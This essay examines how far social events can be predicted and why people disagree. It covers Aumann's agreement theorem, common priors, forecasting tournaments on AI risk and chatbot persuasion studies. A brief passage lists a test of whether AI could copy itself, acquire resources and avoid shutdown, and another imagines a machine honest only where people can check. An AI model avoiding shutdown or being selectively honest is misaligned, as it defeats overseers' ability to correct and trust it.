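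To support this, he points out that Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, mostly on geopolitical questions, compared with 0.04 for markets on sports. He concludes that they have already removed three times as much uncertainty as Reeves's result suggests is possible. But easy questions can produce the same figure. Suppose that half of a set of questions have a true chance of 1%, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, and that the other half are coin tosses. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, while the best possible probabilities score about 0.13. A forecaster who merely recognises the obvious questions therefore gains 0.12, and nobody can do better. The professionals' lead shows that geopolitics has more obvious questions than sport, but we can't infer from it how much of the remaining error anyone could remove.

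Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will become far better at forecasting than the best humans. To estimate how much better, he assumes that AI will improve on people by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before it. He then imagines an event that will happen but that a prediction market puts at 50%, and estimates the probability the best possible AI would give such an event on average.

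| Assumed size of the improvement | Average forecast for an event that happens |
|---|---|
| From simple models to prediction markets | 54% |
| From professional forecasters to Samotsvety, a leading human team | 56% |
| From the best human chess players to the best programs | 62% |

If the forecasts are well calibrated, even an average of 54% would be valuable to anyone who makes decisions on questions priced at 50%, though Alexander admits that it could sound disappointing. A system that sorted these questions into two equal groups, with true chances of 64% and 36%, would give the events that happened an average probability of 0.64² + 0.36² = 54%. For an average of 62%, the groups would need true chances of about 75% and 25%.

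The estimates are rough, and Alexander says he relied partly on AI for the arithmetic. The chess comparison is the least convincing, because both players see the whole board and nothing is left to chance. Better reasoning is enough to improve at chess but may not be enough to improve at forecasting, which may require facts that nobody has.

An improvement of 4 points might be what Reeves means by "slightly" better than people, while Alexander finds it exciting. Part of their dispute is about what to call smaller gains, though they also disagree about how likely larger ones are. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, gives a more modest reason to expect some progress. AI systems still fail to open some web pages that people can read, and they sometimes misapply probability. Developers can fix at least some of these faults without discovering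 anything new about the world.

### Lives that statistics could not predict

Most studies of how predictable social life is don't use forecasting questions. The largest test on individual lives was the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues reported in 2020. Researchers had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams almost 13,000 pieces of information about the families, covering the children's lives from birth to age nine. For about half the families, they also supplied six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams then had to predict these outcomes for families whose results the organisers withheld.

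The best predictions explained about 20% of the variation in school grades and in material hardship, and only about 5% for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well, so the extra data and modern methods added very little in this case.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the 5% means that a model's Brier score is 5% lower than the score from always predicting the average. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* warns that such figures are hard to compare across outcomes, because some outcomes are much rarer than others. About 6% of the families were evicted, so always predicting 6% scores 0.0564, and a 5% improvement lowers this to 0.0536. If a tenth of the families had a 22% risk of eviction and the rest had a risk of about 4%, a forecaster could achieve that improvement by telling the two groups apart. A charity with limited money could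 make good use of this forecast, even though 78% of the higher-risk families would not be evicted.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families at length to investigate why the predictions had failed. They separate two sources of error. A model may lack the necessary information, either because the survey didn't ask for it or because it concerns a later event, such as a death in the family at twelve when the data stop at age nine. A model may also have too few families to learn from, even if the survey collected the right information. Collecting the same data on more families would reduce only the second type of error. The interviews can suggest causes but can't measure how much each contributes, and it is easy to explain a teenager's grades after learning what they were.

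Lifespans are even harder to predict from basic facts about people. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, the best of several algorithms explained 1.3% of the variation in age at death. Nearly all its predictions fell between 76 and 82, so it could hardly distinguish people who died young from those who reached old age. But the algorithms used mainly social and demographic information, and a doctor with a patient's scans would do better, at least for patients who were already ill.

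New kinds of data can therefore raise a ceiling that looked firm. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used language models to analyze essays that people born in Britain in 1958 wrote as children. The essays predicted their cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. Earlier statistical methods could make little use of such essays. The study and the Challenge predicted different outcomes, though, and an essay can't reveal an eviction that depends on what a landlord decides years later.

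### Running history more than once

A forecaster normally sees only what happened "in the single timeline we have access to", as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) puts it. The Music Lab experiment, by Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006), created several timelines. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. The experimenters randomly assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

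All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, but the hits differed from world to world. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no download counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. The rest could finish almost anywhere. The song ranked 26th on this measure of quality came first in one world and 40th in another. Someone who knew exactly how good every song was, and how the public as a whole behaved, still couldn't have named the winner in advance.

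A simple model shows how copying can produce this result. Two equally good songs start with one download each, and every new visitor picks one with probability proportional to its downloads so far. An early lead attracts more downloads, which preserve the lead. Before the first visitor arrives, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. But if the first 100 visitors split 70 to 30, the leading song will almost certainly end up with between 60% and 80% of downloads.

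Martin and colleagues use the term "peeking" for predicting an outcome from its early results. A film's opening weekend predicts its total takings fairly well, but comes too late to help the studio decide which film to make. The researchers therefore used only information available before a post appeared to predict how widely it would spread on Twitter. Their best model explained less than half of the variation, even with unusually good information, including how identical content had spread before.

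To find out whether the missing half could be predicted at all, they simulated posts spreading through an artificial network, where they could give the forecaster perfect knowledge of the network and of each post's appeal. This made much better predictions possible, but even small errors in estimating a post's appeal considerably lowered the limit on accuracy. They conclude that the practical limit is probably close to what their model had already achieved.

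The Music Lab is stronger evidence for a ceiling than the Twitter study, because its experimenters observed different outcomes from the same starting point, whereas the Twitter limit depends on how well the simulation represents real people. But it shows only that the outcome was unpredictable from the songs and the public's average tastes. Each world had different visitors, who arrived in a different order. A forecaster who knew every visitor's tastes and the order of arrival might have predicted each world's hits. Nobody has that information before a song comes out, so the uncertainty is irreducible in practice.

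### What a plateau would show

If AI forecasters improve until they clearly beat the best human teams, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about the human limit. Alexander expects a decisive answer within two years, and thinks a plateau near the human level would suggest that level is special. Reeves disagrees with this inference. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill, so he thinks we could infer nothing about a machine's ability at mathematics or programming from its failure to beat people at forecasting.

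A plateau would be weaker evidence about a ceiling than continued improvement, because AI systems could stop improving for other reasons. They learn from much the same text, search the same news and, on ForecastBench, read the same market prices. If they all lack the same important fact, they will get stuck at about the same score. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) accepts that there is a ceiling on how well social events can be predicted but says nobody yet knows where it is.

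The choice of questions can also produce a plateau. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within 5 points of 0 or 100%. If an event priced at 4% doesn't happen, even a forecaster who gave it 0% would beat the price by only 0.0016 in Brier score. An average score can hide progress in particular subjects. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2025) found that the accuracy of language models varies greatly with the subject and wording of the question, so accuracy could reach its limit in one subject while still improving in another.

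If scores plateau, researchers could investigate why by giving the systems new kinds of information. If private sales records or local interviews improved the scores, the earlier limit would have come from the data. If several such additions made no difference, a real ceiling would become more likely, though there could always be another source to try.

The Forecasting Research Institute is also using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, in which researchers can measure the true probability of each outcome by replaying a saved game many times and counting how often it happens. They can then compare an AI system's forecasts with the best possible probabilities instead of with one outcome. They can also change a single decision to see its effect. A game is much simpler than a country, so this would not show how predictable real politics is, but it could show how close today's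 forecasters get to a known ceiling.

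## When a trusted prediction would make people agree

Even accurate forecasts can end a disagreement only if both sides accept them. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that some people should stop disagreeing about facts even without a superior forecaster. His theorem concerns people who revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for taking account of new evidence, and who have a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same probabilities if they had the same information. It states that if two such people's probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities are equal.

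### What common knowledge requires

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose instructor will be late. Each student may know this but think that no other student does. If one of them says it aloud, they all know that the others know it too.

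People can reach common knowledge of their probabilities by announcing them in turn. For example, a card has a number from 1 to 4, each equally likely, and Alice and Bob want to know the chance that it is 1 or 4. Alice knows only whether the number is above 2, and Bob knows only whether it is 4. Each knows what kind of information the other has. The number is 1.

| Speaker | Chance announced | What the listener can work out |
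|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1/2 | Nothing, because she would say 1/2 with either pair |
| Bob | 1/3 | The card is not 4, or he would have said 1 |
| Alice | 1/2 | The card is not 3, or she would now have said 0 |
| Bob | 1/2 | They agree |

After the first two announcements, Alice and Bob have heard each other's numbers and still disagree. This doesn't contradict Aumann's theorem, because Bob can't yet tell whether Alice will keep to 1/2 after hearing his answer. When she repeats 1/2, he changes his mind.

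The proof of the theorem starts with the smallest set of possibilities that Alice and Bob commonly know to contain the truth, which is {1, 2} at the end of their conversation. If Alice's probability p is common knowledge, her answer would be p no matter what she had learned within that set. The chance of the event given the whole set is an average of her possible answers, so it is also p. By the same reasoning, if Bob's probability q is common knowledge, that chance is q. With a common prior there is only one such chance, so p = q.

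Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that an exchange of this kind always ends in agreement if each person has finitely many possible pieces of information. They also showed that, for any number n, there is a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 rounds and agree in the next. For this reason, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, count a conversation as finished only when neither person will ever change her mind again.

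Two people can also agree without having pooled what they know. *Review We Can't Disagree Forever* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and estimate the chance that the results match. Whatever they roll, both say 1/6, so they agree from the start and learn nothing by exchanging probabilities. If both rolled a six, telling each other their rolls would make them certain of a match. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare, because they depend on exact ties. If the dice were slightly uneven, each roll would lead to a slightly different probability, and an ideal listener could infer the six from "17.0%". A human listener probably couldn't, so people do better to share their observations as well as their conclusions.

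Announcing probabilities can also change the estimates of people who already agree. In another of the review's examples, a coin lands on one side 90% of the time, and heads and tails are equally likely to be the favoured side. Someone tosses it twice, and each of two people sees one of the tosses, chosen at random. Both see heads, so both put the chance that the coin favours heads at 90%. When one announces this, the other raises her estimate to 94%, because they may have seen different tosses that both landed heads. In Aumann's kind of conversation, people treat each other's opinions as evidence of what the other has seen, whereas averaging their estimates would have left both at 90%.

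### How much conversation it takes

Two people with years of different experience might seem to need years to reach agreement. They don't, as Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement*. If two people with a common prior take turns announcing their estimates, they will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

1/(δε²)

messages. To have a 75% chance of agreeing within 25 percentage points, they need at most 64. The limit doesn't depend on how much either of them knows.

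The proof tracks the average of the squared estimates, taken over everything that might be true. This average rises as people learn, because better-informed estimates lie further from the overall average, just as a skilled forecaster has higher resolution. While the two people still have at least a δ chance of disagreeing by more than ε, every message raises the average by more than δε². The average can never exceed 1, so the chance of such a disagreement must eventually fall below δ. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) proves similar results for people estimating several quantities at once.

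Aaronson had expected the length of the conversation to explain why real people fail to agree, but concluded that it was not a major barrier. His argument is less convincing about the computation they would need. His method for people with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/ε⁶, which is 4,096 for an accuracy of 25 percentage points, and he accepts that it isn't practical. He also calculates the probability of success from the prior that the two people share, so if that prior is badly wrong, the guarantee means only that both of them expect to agree. Even if they do agree, their estimate may not be good. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) includes among its open questions when an agreed estimate will be approximately correct.

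In Aaronson's example, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of existing by 2050, and Alice, having heard him, replies that she thinks it is 90%. In an ordinary argument, she might hope to bring him up to 10 or 15%. But if they share a prior, she should expect him to move to 90% on average, because she has already taken into account whatever evidence led him to say 5%. He may end up at 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows.

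### Why they would not bet

People who cannot knowingly disagree also have no reason to bet against each other. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, give an example in which two people consider an even bet of one dollar on an event. One would win if it happens (the backer) and the other if it doesn't (the opponent). A test has five possible results, with these probabilities:

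| Test result | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The result is 3, but neither person knows this. The backer learns that it is 3 or 4, which gives the event a 2/3 chance of happening. The opponent learns that it is 2 or 3, which gives the event a 1/3 chance, so the bet seems good to both.

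Each should also consider what the other's willingness to bet implies. The opponent can recognise a 1 and would refuse to bet after seeing it. So if the backer has learned "1 or 2" and the opponent is willing, the result must be 2, which is bad for the backer, who should therefore refuse. Likewise, the opponent should refuse on learning "4 or 5", because the backer can recognise a 5. That leaves a bet only when the backer has learned "3 or 4" and the opponent "2 or 3". The result must then be 3, which makes the event exactly as likely to happen as not, so anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will decline.

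Milgrom and Stokey prove in general that if people have already made every trade they wanted, new private information cannot lead them to trade again, provided it is common knowledge that each of them finds the trade acceptable. They can have different priors about the event, as long as they agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be if the event were going to happen and if it weren't.

Hirshleifer gives the example of a person who secretly learns what next year's harvest will be and grows rich at her neighbours' expense. Milgrom and Stokey reply that rational neighbours would see what she was offering to sell and guess why. But in real markets, they might not be able to tell her from people who are selling because they need cash. People who bet against each other with no such motive must not meet one of the conditions of Milgrom and Stokey's theorem. For instance, they may underestimate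 how much the other's eagerness to bet reveals, or they may read the same evidence differently.

### Deferring to one source

A shared predictor could bring people together on much weaker conditions. Suppose that each person, on hearing the predictor give an event probability p, adopts p as her own:

P(event | the predictor announces p) = p

If this holds for two people, one announcement makes them agree. They don't need a common prior or any knowledge of each other, and neither has to infer the evidence behind the other's opinion. The neighbours with the oak could start with estimates of 20% and 1%, but if both defer to a predictor that gives the tree a 3% chance of falling on the garage, both will say 3%.

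Before the announcement, they would still disagree about what the number would be. Someone who plans to defer to the predictor must already expect its number to equal her own on average. If she expects it to be higher or lower, she should change her own number now. So the woman expects about 20% and her neighbour expects about 1%, and the actual figure surprises her more than him.

People who trust the same predictor agree only on the questions they have asked it. If they accept a 50% chance of a drought and a 50% chance of a strike, they can still disagree about the chance of both happening, which could be anything from 0 to 50%. It also makes sense to defer to a predictor only if it has used everything one knows. Good calibration is not enough, because someone who sees a black cloud should not adopt a 30% forecast of rain made without that information, even if it rains on 30% of the days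 with that forecast.

Aumann's theorem requires people to have the same prior beliefs about everything relevant, but people who defer to a predictor need to agree only that it deserves their trust.

### When the same answer drives people apart

A hypothetical machine answers yes-or-no questions about the future. Either its answers are always right, or it is rigged to answer "yes" every time. Two people both give an event a 50% chance. One, the believer, is 90% sure that the machine is always right. The other, the doubter, gives this only a 10% chance. They ask about the event, and the machine answers "yes".

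Let h be a person's probability that the machine is honest. An honest machine answers "yes" half the time, always correctly. A rigged one answers "yes" every time and is right half the time. The chance of the event after a "yes" is therefore

0.5 / (0.5h + 1 − h) = 1/(2 − h)

After the announcement, the believer gives the event a probability of 91% and the doubter gives it 53%. They agreed exactly beforehand and are now 38 points apart, although they heard the same answer and neither made a mistake. They had disagreed about the machine all along, but this didn't affect what they thought about the event until the announcement.

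If the event happens, they learn nothing about the machine, because an honest machine and a rigged one are equally likely to give a correct "yes". A "no" would show that the machine is honest, since the rigged one never gives that answer. The problem is harder if the rigged machine answers "yes" nine times out of ten, whatever the truth. On a question with even odds, an honest machine gives a correct "no" with probability 0.5 and the rigged one with probability 0.05, so each correct "no" multiplies the odds that the machine is honest by ten.

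| Correct "no" answers so far | Doubter's trust in the machine | Doubter's probability after the next "yes" | Believer's probability after the next "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 1 | 53% | 69% | 99% |
| 2 | 92% | 93% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.99% |

Three correct answers of the right kind almost eliminate the disagreement. A predictor that gives probabilities instead of definite answers would need a longer track record to do the same. Real people may not follow this arithmetic, but experiments on persuasion and trust can test whether they do.

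The repair depends on somebody finding out whether each "no" was right. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 before then, or ever check a claim about what would have happened if the losing candidate had won. An excellent record on next month's events doesn't show that a machine can be trusted on everything else. A machine that is honest only where people can check would have the same record as one that is honest about everything, so no number of correct answers changes the odds between them. If the believer starts out 90% confident that the machine is honest about everything and the doubter 10%, they will stay there, and a "yes" about the year 2100 will leave them 91% and 53% confident in that answer for life.

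People could doubt a system's long-range predictions without suspecting fraud. Developers can correct a system's mistakes only where they learn the outcomes, so it could be excellent on short-range questions and poor on distant ones. People could look for other evidence, such as how the system works or the explanations it produces for its answers, but they might interpret that evidence differently too.

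### Whether shared evidence brings opinions together

A classic result in statistics gives reason to expect that people with different priors will eventually agree. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people watch the same endless stream of data, and neither rules out anything the other considers possible, their forecasts of everything still to come will converge.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* simulates two people watching tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. The sceptic starts out as if she had already seen one head and eight tails, so she gives heads a chance of 1/9, or 11%. The optimist starts with the opposite, and gives it 89%. After n tosses their forecasts for the next one are exactly 7/(n + 9) apart. That is 78 points at the start, 24 points after 20 tosses and about 1 point after 600. (QuantEcon points out that the theorem of 1962 does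 not strictly apply to a coin with a fixed bias, for which a different theorem gives the same result.)

Even after 600 tosses, they don't agree about everything. They still differ by 23 percentage points on how likely it is that the share of heads will be above about 64% in the very long run. If one had started out certain that the coin was fair and the other certain that it landed heads 60% of the time, no number of tosses would have changed either one's mind. Similarly, someone who gives a predictor no chance of being honest will never learn to trust it.

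Most proofs that people will come to agree about a hidden fact assume that they know how the evidence depends on it. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that even a vanishingly small doubt about how the evidence depends on the fact can leave a large and permanent disagreement.

In an invented example, an economist and her colleague will read an endless series of studies on whether a policy works, and both start out thinking there is a 50% chance that it does. She is almost certain that the share of favourable studies will settle just above 70% if the policy works and just above 30% if it doesn't. He is almost certain that it will settle just below 70% if the policy works and just below 30% if it doesn't. Each therefore expects to learn the truth. The share settles at 70.05%, and she concludes that the policy works. He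 had thought this result very unlikely either way. If he had given it 1 chance in 1,000 when the policy works and 9 chances in 1,000 when it doesn't, he now thinks there is only a 10% chance that the policy works. If a share just above 30% would likewise have left him 90% sure that the policy works, she could have predicted before reading any studies that they would never agree.

I chose those doubts to produce the disagreement, and not every small doubt does so. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the outcome depends on how likely people think results far from their expectations are. Agreement usually survives if they consider such results as rare as the extremes of a bell curve, but it can fail if they consider them somewhat more likely. Opinions may also stay close for a long time before they separate.

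This kind of doubt is reasonable. In one of their examples, a university president hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three articles there would make her favour a candidate for promotion, and five would make her favour the candidate more strongly. But if the candidate had 2,000, the president would start to doubt what she had been told about the journal.

The two results are compatible. The economist and her colleague will agree about what share of future studies will be favourable, as Blackwell and Dubins would expect, and disagree only about whether the policy works. Shared evidence leads people to agree about what they will all eventually observe, but not necessarily about the hidden facts they infer from it, which include most claims about causes. A predictor's record is limited in the same way, since it can establish trust only on questions whose answers people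 get to see.

### Whether reasonable people must share a prior

If rational people had to share a prior, persistent disagreement would be a sign that someone was being irrational or dishonest. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson have defended roughly this view. According to a summary on the economics website Econlib, merely knowing another person's opinion reveals so much about what she knows that differences in information cannot sustain a disagreement.

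The best argument for common priors concerns where different priors could come from. If Alice and Bob differ because they had different teachers, then they had the same prior before they met those teachers and have only learned different things since. The same reasoning applies to every earlier influence back to conception, when only their genes differ. Aaronson, who sets out the argument before rejecting its conclusion, asks how much confidence anyone should have in an opinion they would have reversed if their genes had been different. Hanson adds that people should have a view about which priors they might have been born with, and that, given such a view, Alice has no reason to favour the prior she happened to get.

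Aaronson replies that nothing in physics, biology or neuroscience predicts a common prior. Young children at Sunday school, for example, are not updating a shared set of probabilities over all possible religions. It is also unclear what would determine the right prior. Shared human genes can't determine it, because a prior that covers everything must include the possibility of having been born as some other creature, and that creature would have to reason the same way about us. A rule that favours simple explanations doesn't settle it either, because it has to measure simplicity by the length of a computer program, which depends on the programming language. The economist Faruk Gul has questioned whether the assumption makes sense at all, since there was never a time when people had no information. Aumann argued that a common prior need only be a useful idealisation, but Aaronson answers that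 it isn't useful for understanding disagreement.

Hanson's argument gives people a reason to hold their opinions less firmly, because an accident of birth is not evidence. But Alice and Bob can't use it to work out which number to move to unless they already agree about how likely each prior was to be a good one. Aaronson thinks there may be more than one rational prior, though he doesn't conclude that all priors are equally rational. He also thinks Alice can calculate what she would believe if she had Bob's prior without having to adopt it.

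A predictor also needs a prior. After 600 tosses, a system that started with the sceptic's prior and one that started with the optimist's would give nearly the same forecast. But if engineers had tried a new type of reactor only twice, and it had worked both times, the system with the sceptic's prior would give the third attempt a 27% chance of success, and the one with the optimist's prior would give it 91%. Both forecasts would be honest and based on the same data. Someone who completely trusted a system's forecasts to be honest could therefore still have a reason not to adopt them, and that reason would be stronger when there was less evidence.

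## What people do when shown better evidence and forecasts

In theory, rational people who share a prior and know each other's probabilities should agree. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice had well-informed people debate at length the danger AI poses to humanity, and both times they disagreed about as much at the end as at the start.

### Two long arguments about AI

From June to October 2022, the Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters estimated the probability of disasters caused by AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would drive humanity extinct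 by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

Critics replied that the two sides had not engaged with each other enough, and that few of the specialists could make a good case for worrying about AI. In April and May 2023 the Institute therefore tried again, with 22 people who discussed only the risk from AI. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The organisers found eleven "concerned" participants, partly through Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and expected them to put the risk above 10%. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant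 spent 31. They debated on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, where the two had to summarise each other's views.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end |
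|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap is clearer in odds. 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and 0.10% is odds of 1 to 999, so the concerned group's odds were 333 times the sceptics'. By the end they were still about 208 times as high. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 208 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

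Little of even this small movement came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release. The organisers had also chosen people for their strong views, so some might have moved towards the middle anyway.

### What the difference rested on

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for the source of the disagreement. Misunderstanding seems to explain little of it, since in a final survey each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written. The sceptics thought a catastrophe would require many things to go wrong in a short time, and that killing everyone is hard. The concerned participants thought avoiding one would require many things to go right,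 because nobody knows how to make sure a powerful AI system has safe goals, and competition discourages developers from being careful.

Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement either. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions that might change people's minds and would mostly have answers by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

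There is a mathematical reason why a single question rarely does better. Suppose that both sides give METR's finding a 20% chance. A concerned person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% would raise this to 45% after such a finding and lower it to 20% otherwise. A sceptic at 1% would move to 3% or 0.5%. The gap between them would become 42 points with probability 0.2 or 19.5 points with probability 0.8, so on average it would be

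0.2 × 42 + 0.8 × 19.5 = 24

They are already 24 points apart. The same holds for other numbers, because each person's present probability is the average of the probabilities she might hold after learning the answer. If two people agree about how likely each answer is, and no answer would reverse which of them gives the higher probability, they can't expect the question to bring them closer. They would have to disagree about how likely the answers are, and in the 2022 tournament the two camps often agreed about AI's near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* makes the similar point that if one question could settle much of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less to begin with.

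Perfect forecasts of events up to 2030 might therefore have left most of this disagreement unresolved. But the organisers asked about the cruxes only one at a time, and learning many answers together could have a larger effect.

The groups differed much more about speed. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly every economically important field by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included disasters such as the loss of half the population, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one very bad outcome, and the sceptics 30%.

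These expectations came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. A commenter on the Institute's summary suggested that the topic might produce this last difference, because someone who predicts a break with history has to argue for it step by step, whereas an opponent can point to the historical record. If so, the two groups might swap methods in a debate where the sceptics predicted the break.

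Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation of the tournament, which is that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they don't risk embarrassment for decades. They report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried other people were. The difference between long-term and short-term forecasts is weak evidence, because anyone who sincerely expected the danger to arrive late in the century would make the same forecasts. The overestimate fits their explanation better, though someone who mostly talks to worried colleagues could make that mistake honestly.

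### Whether accuracy separated the camps

A track record could show which camp to trust. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Institute scored the forecasts on them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both camps had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

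| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent tests, an observer could multiply these ratios and raise the odds that the specialists understood AI better by a factor of about 65. But if the same fast progress explains all four, the factor is only between two and four.

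The superforecasters' predictions were more accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Specialists had expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk they expected.

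These questions were a poor test of the camps. Many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of assuming no change. More answers are due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the specialists 9%. But even if one camp proved clearly more accurate, that wouldn't test its forecasts for 2100.

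### When accuracy pays

Some factual disagreements shrink when people have a reason to answer correctly. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) asked Americans factual questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently. Only some respondents could improve their chances in a prize draw for an Amazon gift card by getting more answers right (Marginal Revolution, *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay*, 2013). The gap between the parties was about 55% smaller in that group, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog.

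The average chance of winning was about 1 in 100, so if the card were worth $100 and a typical person got five answers right, each right answer would be worth about 20 cents. Hardly anyone would abandon a sincere belief for 20 cents. Bullock and colleagues conclude that much of the gap was cheerleading, in which people gave the answer that flattered their party without quite believing it. They also paid some respondents for answering "don't know", and found that people often knew when they didn't know the answer. Some of those paid for right answers may have guessed what the researchers considered correct, which would make the change in belief look larger than it was. But some of the remaining gap could be cheerleading that people valued at more than 20 cents.

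A perfect predictor would have to change fewer minds than opinion polls suggest, because many partisans already know or suspect the answer. But it could not end public disagreement, because someone who privately accepts a forecast can keep denying it in front of her friends as long as she loses nothing by it.

Forecasting tournaments give people a longer-lasting incentive. Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018) gives the reasoning behind a study by Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes. Political arguments often present only extremes, such as the claim that a president will either start a ruinous trade war or rescue factory workers. A tournament makes people replace such claims with probabilities and then keeps score. Good Judgment reports that after two years, people who had forecast American domestic events described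 more moderate political attitudes than people who had not, and saw the other side as more moderate.

The cause of the difference is harder to identify. Forecasting for two years takes patience, and if the people who kept it up were more moderate to begin with, the tournament may have changed nothing. The explanation for the paid survey also wouldn't apply here, because policy preferences have no correct answers to reward. Perhaps getting questions wrong made the forecasters less sure of their other opinions.

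### Conversations with a chatbot

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in which about 2,000 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. They instructed it to argue against the theory using evidence that addressed the person's own reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Earlier methods had mostly done worse. In *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a systematic review, about half of the interventions tried to put people in a more critical frame of mind beforehand, and most of these had small effects.

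The result has held up in later experiments, though the effects were smaller. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), people exchanged two rounds of messages with GPT-4o. Their confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100, or about 12%. That implies an average drop from roughly 85 to 75, so the typical participant still thought the theory was probably true. Confidence in other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscientific claims, fell by 5 points.

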